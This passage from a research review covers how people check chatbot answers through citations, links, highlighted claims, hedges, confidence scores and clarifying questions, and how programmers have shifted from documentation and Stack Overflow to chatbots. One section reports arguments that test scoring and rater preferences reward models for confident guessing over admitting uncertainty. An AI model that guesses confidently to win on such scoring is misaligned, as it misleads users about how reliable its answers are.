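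People with links made 0.33 more clicks per answer than people without them. If every extra click opened a source, they opened about one source for every three answers. They also spent about six more seconds per answer, which is too short to read a page, although a few people may have read for much longer. Most of the extra time was spent on the first three answers. Even on the first answer, people who got a bad link trusted the answer about as much as the others did.

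People who trusted the answers more also clicked slightly more and spent slightly less time on each. Li and Aral suggest that trust may make people less critical. The evidence for this is weak because the click count includes clicks on the rating scales, and trust explained only about 0.1% of the variation in clicks or time.

### Warnings without anything to check

The highlighting group saw answers without links. Green text marked claims for which Google had found similar content, and orange marked claims for which it had found different content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange.

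Trust was 0.34 points lower when people saw only orange than when they saw both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points compared with a plain answer, while the two colours together hardly changed it. Li and Aral nevertheless describe both versions as lowering trust.

People spent less time on answers with warning highlights, especially those highlighted only in orange. This may be because they had no source to open, so they could only believe the answer less. In the vehicle experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, by contrast, people could investigate a number highlighted in red by asking again, and many did.

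Warren and colleagues also tested how people react when an answer appears to have sources but they can't open them. They showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots had source icons under the answer, some had labels or percentages showing the chatbot's confidence, and some had neither.

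These additions made little difference to trust, which was slightly higher with source icons than with confidence percentages but often no different from trust in a plain answer. People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63, even though one wrong answer said to water a snake plant every day. Once the researchers told people whether the answer was right, the icons and labels no longer affected trust.

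### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people catch errors, which trust ratings don't show. The researchers asked 308 Americans eight factual questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

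For each question, participants read an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, and some with both or neither. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Participants could open them but were asked not to search elsewhere.

| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
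|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The differences are negative because the questions chosen tended to have wrong answers that sounded more plausible than the right ones, so it is more useful to compare the rows. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is the main evidence that sources can help people tell the two apart.

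Since chatbots usually explain their answers, the most realistic comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with links. Adding links left acceptance of right answers almost unchanged and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, but only from 82.8% to 76.9%.

With links but no explanation, people caught the most errors but also rejected more right answers. On these figures, people would do better with both links and an explanation once the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, they would get 74% of questions right with both, 72% with only an explanation and 69% with only links. This assumes that they would treat a more accurate chatbot the same way.

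Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so people could have caught those errors without opening a source. In one, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. But the contradictions all came from three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

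When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links also lowered the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%. They raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although only 32% of those answers were right.

Some people treated missing links as a warning, and 29 wrote that they had gone against Theta because it gave no sources. Missing links would be a useful cue in a real chatbot only if the chatbot left them out when it had no good source.

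### Who opened the links

Of the 308 participants in Kim and colleagues' study, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one whenever links were available. Participants opened at least one link for 26% of the answers that had links.

When there was no explanation, people opened links for 28% of right answers and 28% of wrong ones. The links therefore did not help people decide which answers to check, although opening one seems to have helped them judge the answer.

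| When Theta was wrong | People who got the question right |
|---|---|
| No links available | 19.5% |
| Links available but not opened | 24.2% |
| At least one link opened | 37.0% |

Even when people opened a link, they got the question wrong 63% of the time. They may have skimmed the page or opened one that lacked the relevant fact. The benefit of opening a link is uncertain, because people who chose to open one may have been more careful in general.

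With the chatbot's right and wrong answers pooled, people who opened a link were right about 11 percentage points more often and took about a minute longer. If opening the link caused the whole difference, it would save time overall whenever a wrong answer wastes more than about nine minutes. Participants got the same pay whether they were right or wrong, so many had little reason to take the extra minute.

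### Does doubt lead to checking, or checking to doubt?

Ding and colleagues found that people gave lower trust ratings to answers when they looked at the citations. The researchers had expected this from the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, people check because they already have doubts. But participants could look at the citations before rating the answer, so what they saw may have lowered their rating.

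Ding and colleagues also compared ratings before and after each check. People who looked at a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less. This is evidence against a lasting loss of trust, but people may still have lost trust in the answer they checked.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that both explanations are partly right. People who opened links rated Theta's justification lower, by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale when the answer was right and by 0.79 when it was wrong. People opened links about equally often for right and wrong answers, so if they did so only because they already had doubts, the two gaps should be similar. The larger gap for wrong answers suggests that reading an accurate source made people more critical of those answers, as a successful check should.

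An experiment could settle the question by randomly choosing which answers people must check and asking for their trust before and after.

### Why the results differ

The main experiments gave people different opportunities and reasons to check.

| Experiment | What people could inspect | Quality of the sources | What people had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Web addresses | Relevant or random | Rate their trust | Citations raised trust, but people rarely looked at them |
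| Li and Aral | Links | Mostly valid, some bad | Rate their trust | Links raised trust slightly, and people missed bad ones |
| Warren and colleagues | Nothing | Icons only | Rate a screenshot | Icons made little difference |
| Kim and colleagues | Links | Relevant and mostly accurate | Choose an answer | People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones |

Sources improved people's judgement in the experiment where they had to choose an answer and could read a relevant page. In the other experiments, people only gave ratings, so they had less reason to check. The experiments also used different questions and measures, so this comparison does not prove that having to choose caused the improvement.

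None of the experiments tested whether people open more sources when they have more time or more to gain. A smaller study by Kim and colleagues suggests that checking depends on circumstances. Sixteen people used ChatGPT to answer questions while thinking aloud to a researcher, and they checked sources 64% of the time when ChatGPT gave them. In 11 cases they answered correctly even though ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of these they had checked a source. Being observed probably made them more careful, so people likely check less often in everyday use.

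Kim and colleagues warn that broken or worthless links might increase overreliance by making an answer look more credible. In everyday use, cited pages do not always support the claim, and some repeat the chatbot's error. People also open them much less often than Kim and colleagues' participants did, so citations reassure many readers who don't check them.

### Showing sources beside the answer

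One way to lower the checking cost is to show information about a source without making the reader leave the answer. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, tested this with 394 people who used a chatbot to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. One group saw no sources, and the others saw each source's title, website and a snippet of text in one of four displays:

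- a list that opened when people clicked a button
- a card that appeared when people moved the mouse over a citation
- a list below each answer
- cards beside the text they supported

People hovered over sources about 24 to 27 times when the list or cards were always visible, and about four or five times in the other two displays. The higher counts probably overstate how much attention people paid, because the mouse can easily cross a visible card by accident.

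Clicks averaged less than one per person in every display, even though people had to exchange at least four messages with the chatbot. They were lowest with the cards that appeared on hover (0.32 per person) and highest with the list behind a button (0.85). He and Liu suggest that people who could see a preview felt less need to open the source. A snippet may be enough to rule out an irrelevant page, but often won't show whether the page supports the claim.

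Cards beside the text also made people agree more with the position in the essay question, such as support for universal health care. If this effect is real, visible sources can make an answer more persuasive without making people examine it more closely. But the estimate applies to a hypothetical conversation with no citations, and the effect appeared to shrink as citations increased, so we can infer little from it about the conversations people actually had.

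He and Liu tested the same four displays on 372 people in a follow-up, *Seeing to Think?* (2026). This time, participants had to cite at least four sources in their essays, which gave everyone a reason to use them. Cards that appeared on hover made it easy to check sources while writing. As citations became denser, people with cards beside the text wrote essays that scored higher for critical thinking and synthesis than those of the other groups. An automated system scored the essays. Higher scores also don't show that people caught more false claims.

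### Showing the supporting passage

A chatbot could also quote the passage behind each claim, so readers don't have to search a whole page for it. The eight AI users Warren and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer excerpts and details that expanded within the answer. One liked an excerpt because "it's saying exactly which part was taken from the source". Another said they would probably skip a link if they were in a rush.

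People seem to use evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), non-experts judged whether claims were true with help from an AI system, and could easily inspect the evidence behind its verdict. They consistently used the evidence to check the AI. They used it less when they also had a written explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. A wrong but convincing explanation could therefore still discourage people from checking.

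Participants also tried to work out where the evidence came from, although the researchers had deliberately hidden this. Showing a passage without its publisher omits information that readers want when judging it.

In an experiment by Irons and colleagues, people given three relevant paragraphs caught more errors in less time than people given the full article, though they also rejected more correct answers. This is the best evidence that showing people relevant passages makes checking more efficient. But everyone in the experiment had to judge every answer, so it doesn't show that people would check more often if a chatbot quoted its sources.

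None of these experiments compared how many of a chatbot's errors people caught with quoted passages and with ordinary links. Quoted passages could also mislead readers if the chatbot chooses them badly. Someone asking about ibuprofen and lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, might see a sentence stating that most adults can take ibuprofen, while a warning about ACE inhibitors appears in the next paragraph of the source. The quotation would be accurate and quick to check, but the reader would have to open the full page to find the warning.

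## Does hedging help people decide which answers to check?

A link makes an answer easier to check, but users still have to decide which answers are worth the time. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" could help if chatbots hedged mainly when they were likely to be wrong. Users could then check the hedged answers and accept the rest.

Hedging helps people decide which answers to check only if chatbots hedge more when they are more likely to be wrong, and readers understand the hedges as intended. Readers must then respond to a hedge by checking the answer, rather than ignoring the hedge or rejecting the answer outright. The evidence is weakest for the first of these conditions.

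### How much a hedge can reveal

A hedge is informative only if it comes with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Suppose that a share *p* of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that it hedges a share *h*₁ of its wrong answers and *h*₀ of its right ones. The odds that a hedged answer is wrong are

*p* / (1 − *p*) × *h*₁ / *h*₀

In the earlier example where only the hedged answers were worth checking, the chatbot hedged 75% of its wrong answers and 25% of its right ones. The second fraction is then 75/25, or 3, so a hedge triples the odds of an error from 1:9 to 1:3, which raises the chance of an error from 10% to 25%.

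If a chatbot hedges every answer, *h*₁ and *h*₀ are both 100% and the fraction is 1, so a hedged answer is as likely to be wrong as any other. Readers may become warier of the chatbot in general, but the hedges don't help them decide which answers to check.

### Does the wording follow the model's confidence?

Researchers often estimate a language model's internal confidence in an answer by asking it the same question many times. If 40% of the other responses agree with the answer, they estimate the model's confidence at about 0.4. They can then compare this figure with how decisive the answer sounds.

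In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) measured how closely the decisiveness of 16 models' answers matched the models' internal confidence on ten sets of questions. They rated decisiveness from 0 to 1 and calculated the score as 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and internal confidence. A statement with no hedging has a decisiveness of 1, so if the model's internal confidence in it is 0.4, it scores 0.4.

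Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models' average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54. A model that always sounded certain would get about 0.5, because the final score gives equal weight to every level of confidence. The models came close to this, often using no hedges even when their internal confidence was very low. With the best prompt for each set of questions, asking them to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Longer instructions that told models to reflect on their confidence improved scores by up to 61%.

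These scores don't directly show how useful the hedges are. By the same formula, a model that gave every answer an identical hedge expressing 50% confidence would score about 0.75. That is better than any of the 16 models scored with the simpler prompts, but the hedges wouldn't help readers decide which answers to check.

A model might also use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently enough for readers to learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each phrase, they calculated the model's average internal confidence when it used it.

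The averages for different phrases were close together and varied by type of question. For GPT-5, a phrase's average differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.11 on questions of the same type and 0.26 on other types. The ranking of phrases appeared fairly stable for most models, largely because it included answers with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those answers out, the correlation between one model's rankings on different sets of questions fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Readers may therefore learn more from whether an answer contains a hedge than from which hedge it uses.

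### Confidence and correctness

Tests by Kelly and colleagues suggest that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so even hedges that perfectly matched its internal confidence would leave some errors unflagged.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared how confident models' answers sounded with whether they were correct. The table gives the results for OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on three sets of factual questions. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounded more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

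| How the model expressed confidence | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its usual wording | 76% | 54% | 57% |
| In hedges, after an instruction to hedge when uncertain | 81% | 60% | 67% |
| As a number, on request | 81% | 74% | 79% |

On two of the three sets, the model's usual wording was barely better than guessing. The higher figures for SimpleQA may partly reflect refusals, which the researchers counted as zero confidence. SimpleQA had the hardest questions, and gpt-5-mini got only about 20% of them right.

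Numerical confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as hedges did, but they can still mislead readers. If a model gives 95% for its right answers and 90% for its wrong ones, it ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but a reader would accept both. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found that models' stated scores matched their accuracy less closely than their hedges did, and that their internal probabilities matched it most closely.

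*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Readers who use a model's stated confidence to decide what to check will therefore check too few of the answers that most need checking.

Part of the problem seems to be turning a probability into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts of events such as floods and had them describe each one with a phrase from a fixed list, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same forecast again, but their phrases didn't reliably get stronger as the probability rose. They did even worse at describing how uncertain the forecast itself was. Giving them the exact figures did not solve the problem. However,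 most of the models were small, and the scoring penalised any model that left some phrases unused.

### Why models sound certain

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests reward models for guessing. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, and a reader could not have told from any one of those dates that it was a guess.

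Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model has a chance *r* of being right, guessing earns *r* points on average and admitting ignorance earns none. A model that developers tune to do well on such tests will therefore learn to guess. If each wrong answer cost *k* points, guessing would earn *r* − *k*(1 − *r*), which is above zero only when

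*r* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. With a three-point penalty, that threshold rises to 75%. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because adding a few new tests for hallucination would leave most of the incentive to guess in place.

Human feedback may push models the same way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so models learn to sound confident even when they are likely to be wrong. These arguments help explain why hedges are rare and unreliable, and suggest that different incentives could improve hedging.

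### What readers infer from the wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of a model's internal confidence reaches the reader. Across the experiments, 301 Americans read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, each with a short explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

The models' internal probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' normal explanations did so only 59% or 60% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, they also tended to overestimate how reliable the answers were. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that readers could not get from the text.

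In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Readers' confidence followed this wording closely, so people understand simple hedges.

Readers were also more confident in answers with longer explanations. The longest explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest versions gave only the answer and the hedge in about nine words. The extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest versions, a difference that could be due to chance. A long explanation can therefore offset a hedge by making the answer seem more reliable than it is.

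Steyvers and colleagues then picked out the cases in which the hedge matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But the readers didn't answer more questions correctly themselves. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to do better, and they had to judge each answer from what they knew and what the model had written.

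Small differences in wording can have a large effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases:

| How the answer began | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

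"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean nearly the same thing, yet the rates at which people relied on answers with these phrases differed by 32 percentage points. People relied on answers with "I would answer it's" as much as on those with "I'm fairly sure it's", even though the first phrase expresses no confidence. Readers seem to treat an answer without a clear hedge as fairly reliable, which is risky when models rarely hedge.

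### Readers of different languages

People who speak different languages may also read hedges differently. Terranova and colleagues collected 80 answers with varying degrees of certainty in each of seven languages. Native speakers then gave the lowest and highest confidence that each answer might express.

Even a single reader usually took a hedge to cover a wide range of confidence levels, averaging from 22 percentage points for Italian to 29 for Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the least certain phrases than most other groups, and Japanese speakers read less confidence into the most certain ones. But only seven to ten people rated each language, and a model wrote the phrases separately for each language, so some of the differences may come from the phrases rather than the readers.

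This vagueness may not matter much for deciding whether to check. In the appointment example, one reader might take a phrase to mean 60% confidence and another 80%, but those imply a 40% and a 20% chance of error, both well above the 6.25% threshold, so both readers should check. The vagueness matters more when errors do little harm or checks are slow.

### What people do after reading a hedge

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested whether hedges change what people do. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any other source. Three groups saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The fourth group got no AI answers.

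| What people saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Got the question right | Searched the web themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI answers, half with a first-person hedge | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| AI answers, half with an impersonal hedge | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |

People who saw AI answers without hedges did worse than people with no AI, who also took less time. First-person hedges removed most of this disadvantage. An exploratory analysis suggests that the hedges helped because people accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

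The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges could not have shown people which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, accuracy was 75.7% on hedged answers and 73.6% on the others, both well above the 63.9% for people who saw no hedges. The hedges therefore seem to have made people more careful with all the answers. That caution is useful when half the answers are wrong, but would help less with a chatbot that is usually right.

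People searched the web more often for hedged answers than for others. In the first-person group, they reported doing so for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. They did not open the AI's own links more often when it hedged, although several said that hedges had prompted them to. One participant assumed that the AI was mostly right whenever it seemed confident. If chatbots often state errors confidently, a few hedges could make people trust the unhedged answers too much.

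First-person hedges may not work better than impersonal ones. Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges had a clear effect on agreement and accuracy and impersonal hedges did not, but the experiment found no clear difference between the two wordings on either measure. People in the impersonal group agreed with 70.9% of hedged answers and 84.7% of unhedged ones, a larger gap than in the first-person group.

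Microsoft has since included first-person hedges, such as "I am 60% confident that", in its design guidance. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with a system's actual users.

### Marking words and steps

A hedge at the start of an answer does not show readers which part to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more detailed warnings with 192 people. Each person answered eight hard medical questions and was shown answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could open the links in each chatbot answer or use a search panel beside it.

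One group saw no warnings, and another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the model's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw the answer with red shading on words the model had given a low probability.

| What people saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 82.7% | 51.7% |
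| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Shading on individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% |

Word shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and the increase was about the same for right and wrong answers. None of the warnings clearly changed how many questions people got right.

The shading may have failed because a word's probability is a poor guide to whether a statement is true. A model may assign a word a low probability because several other words would have fitted equally well, and it may assign a high probability to a word in a false claim. The red figures in the vehicle experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues worked much better, but their colour closely matched the errors. Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to select answers for which the warnings were accurate, so their results are closer to what current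 methods can achieve.

Scores for each reasoning step reduced how often participants checked answers. They opened links for an estimated 31.8% of answers, down from 55.7%, and searched the web for 24.7%, down from 34.2%. One participant saw no need to check because the AI had already summarised the key information.

However, people with the diagram were better at choosing which answers to check. They used search to check about a third of the wrong answers but only a sixth of the right ones, whereas the rates for people without warnings did not clearly differ. People with the diagram checked less overall but accepted about as many wrong answers as people without warnings, so checking less did not clearly make their decisions worse.

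### A list of what to check

A system can show readers which claims to check first instead of leaving them to interpret warnings. *U-Lens*, a prototype by Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists the most doubtful claims in a long answer in order of priority, explains the concern with each and suggests how to check it. The researchers compared it with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

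Eighteen people used both displays to prepare an AI-written text for a teammate. With each display, they had to make exactly five checks.

| | Labels on sentences | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes for the whole task | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on claims without an error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements about the claims checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |

People with U-Lens wasted almost none of their checks and finished sooner. The difference in correct judgements could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that U-Lens helps people choose what to check than that it helps them judge what they find.

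The study gave people a strong reason to use the list, because they had a fixed number of checks to make and the researchers had excluded texts with hardly any errors. In a text with a single mistake, most items on such a list would be false alarms. All the participants were between 18 and 26. U-Lens also gave them explanations and advice, so the ranking alone may not explain the results.

### When a hedge leads people to reject right answers

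Checking a right answer usually wastes only a few minutes, but rejecting it can do much more harm. Suppose a chatbot gives 200 answers about appointments like the one in the earlier example, and 20 of them are wrong. The chatbot hedges 60 answers, of which 15 are wrong and 45 are right.

Someone who ignores all 60 hedged answers without looking anything up avoids 15 errors, which saves 15 hours, but also loses 45 right answers. This saves time overall only if doing without a right answer delays them by less than 20 minutes on average. Checking the 60 answers instead takes three hours and still catches 12 of the 15 errors.

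Experiments in which half the answers are wrong can hide this drawback, because people benefit from being suspicious. If the AI in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have got 79% of the questions right without warnings and 73% with a single score. With shaded words they would have got 84%, because they accepted more answers. Accepting every answer would have given them 90%.

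People would probably come to trust an AI more if it were right this often, so these figures are only illustrative. But a hedge that lowers trust in every answer may do more harm than good when the chatbot is much more reliable than its users.

### Disclaimers and refusals

A standing disclaimer, such as a line under every answer warning that the chatbot can make mistakes, can't help people choose which answers to check because it never varies, but it may correct their overall expectations. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about the limits of language models reduced overtrust. In Villavicencio and colleagues' own study, many participants, even in the group that saw no warnings, already knew that AI makes mistakes and gave this as a reason for checking, so they would have learned little from a disclaimer.

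A refusal goes further than a hedge by giving the reader no answer, which prevents errors but also withholds answers that would have been right. In the tests by Liu, Yona and colleagues, refusals made up no more than 5% of responses in any setting, as we would expect if training rewards guessing. Refusals may be more common on sensitive subjects, such as the voting questions that chatbots often failed to answer in Spanish.

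A refusal also forces everyone to look elsewhere, however serious an error would be for them. A hedge lets someone asking about a drug interaction check the answer, while someone settling a friendly argument can accept it.

### Clarifying questions

Chatbots can also deal with uncertainty by asking what the user wants before answering. This can prevent errors caused by vague or incomplete requests, such as those in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues.

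But answering such questions may also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a chatbot for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then got three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the instructions, such as a deadline for installing the lock.

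| | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading each response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted right responses unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted wrong responses unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions felt that the chatbot understood them better and saw less need to double-check, though their ratings of trust did not clearly change. They accepted more right responses and more wrong ones, so they were no better at telling them apart. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable because the responses now matched their preferences, but a response that missed a deadline was still wrong.

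The questions also affected which errors people missed. People accepted 60% of responses with an error in a part of the decision the chatbot had asked about, compared with 43% when the error was in another part. If the chatbot had asked someone whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, they may have assumed that it had dealt with installation properly, and so overlooked the deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question and seeing the choice reflected in the response can make that part of the decision feel settled.

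## What happens when programmers ask a chatbot instead of reading documentation?

A programmer who doubts a chatbot's answer can often test it by running the code. This takes seconds and doesn't require a second source, so programmers can get a lot of use out of answers they don't trust. But code can run and still be wrong, and the documentation they skipped may include a warning about the problem.

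### What a page of documentation adds

Suppose someone building a website in Python needs a random string for a password reset link. If they ask a chatbot only how to make a random string, it may suggest Python's `random` module. The code runs and the strings look random, but an attacker who collects enough of the module's output can work out what comes next.

The module's page in the official documentation warns readers not to use it for security and points them to another module, `secrets`. A programmer who doesn't know about the problem can still come across the warning, because it is on the page they opened for another reason. The page also shows which version of Python it describes and notes when functions changed. The people who maintain Python publish the page, and readers can report mistakes to them.

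A chatbot may mention `secrets` too, especially if the question mentions passwords. But a programmer who doesn't know that the choice of module matters can't tell when an answer has left out `secrets`.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, points out that threads on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, had a date and comments that readers could use to judge whether a solution still worked, while a reply from an AI tool has neither.

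Official documentation also has serious faults. In *How API Documentation Fails* (2015), Uddin and Robillard surveyed 323 software professionals, who considered ambiguous, incomplete and incorrect content the most severe problems. Even accurate pages can be slow to use. In *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), Acar and colleagues had 54 Android developers write code that affected security or privacy, and limited some of them to a single source. Those with only Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those with only the official documentation, but more of their code worked.

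Programmers already had to choose between a quick answer that worked and a slower one that was safer, and chatbots have made the quick answer much faster to get.

### Programmers as foragers

Margaret Burnett and her colleagues at Oregon State University have applied information foraging theory to programmers since the 2000s. In their account, a programmer looking for the cause of a bug is a forager, pieces of code are patches, and function names, comments and the words in the bug report provide the scent.

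In *How Programmers Debug, Revisited*, Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues (2013) watched ten professional programmers debug a real open-source program while thinking aloud. The programmers talked about following scent, meaning cues to where useful information might be, far more often than about hypotheses. A computer model based on scent also predicted where they would go next better than comparable models without it.

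However, the cues were often misleading. In *Foraging and Navigations, Fundamentally*, Piorkowski and colleagues (2016) asked developers to predict the value of each move through the code and the effort it would take. More than half of the moves were less valuable than predicted, and nearly 40% took more effort. This may help explain why chatbots appeal to programmers. Someone who opens a manual doesn't know whether finding the answer will take one minute or twenty, whereas a chatbot nearly always replies within seconds. Programmers can therefore easily predict how long they will wait for a reply, even if they can't easily predict how useful it will be.

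What programmers read also depends on their goal. In *To Fix or to Learn?* (2015), Piorkowski and colleagues gave 11 developers the same bug. Some had to fix it, and the others had to learn enough to help someone else fix it. The two groups looked for information very differently. A programmer who only wants to get the reset link working might skip the warning about `random` even with the documentation open, so chatbots are not the only reason people miss such warnings.

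### The decline of public questions

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow has fallen by more than 99% since its peak, according to Cornelißen's figures from the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (launch of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The count leaves out deleted questions. Moderators and users have had longer to delete old ones, so the real decline is probably steeper.

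The number of questions was already falling before chatbots arrived. Between its peak and the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, it fell by an average of about 7% a year, which many programmers blame on the site's harsh treatment of beginners. Over the next two years it fell by about 58% a year, and chatbots are the most likely cause of the faster decline.

The most knowledgeable people are leaving too. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

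People may still read Stack Overflow's old answers even though they ask fewer questions. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company argues that people now ask fewer simple questions but more advanced ones, and visit the site to verify AI answers. Its own survey supports this only modestly. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents visit less often for simple questions, while 16% visit more often to check the source of an AI answer.

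### The decline of documentation

Figures for documentation are harder to find because each project publishes its own. The best-known case is Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for designing web pages. In January 2026 its creator, Adam Wathan, wrote on GitHub that traffic to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, although more people than ever were using the toolkit. The company sells extra components, which customers mostly discover through the documentation. Wathan said its revenue had fallen by close to 80%, and he blamed AI. These are one company's figures, but we would expect traffic to fall even as use rose if AI tools were reading the documentation for programmers or answering from memory.

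Surveys suggest that most programmers have added AI to their other sources. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* describes a February 2026 survey of almost 900 people, which the company designed with OpenAI. In the survey, 64% used AI to learn, up from 44% in 2025 and 37% in 2024. The earlier figures come from much larger annual surveys, so some of the rise may reflect differences in who answered.

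Only 1% of respondents in February used AI alone, and 58% used both AI and technical documentation. Stack Overflow interprets the overlap as a sign that people check AI answers. This goes beyond the evidence, because the question covered resources people had used over three years. Someone who asked a chatbot about Python on Monday and read a database manual on Friday would count as using both.

AI was the first source for 36% of early-career developers and 39% of those in mid-career. Experienced developers were about as likely to start with documentation (30%) as with AI (29%). Lack of time may be part of the reason people turn to AI, since it was the main obstacle to learning for 35% of those who didn't use AI to learn, but for only 7% of those who did.

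In the 2026 annual survey, 83% of respondents looked for answers by searching online and 70% by asking an AI tool. When they needed a specific answer, 60% still consulted documentation, compared with 72% who consulted colleagues and 63% who consulted the code.

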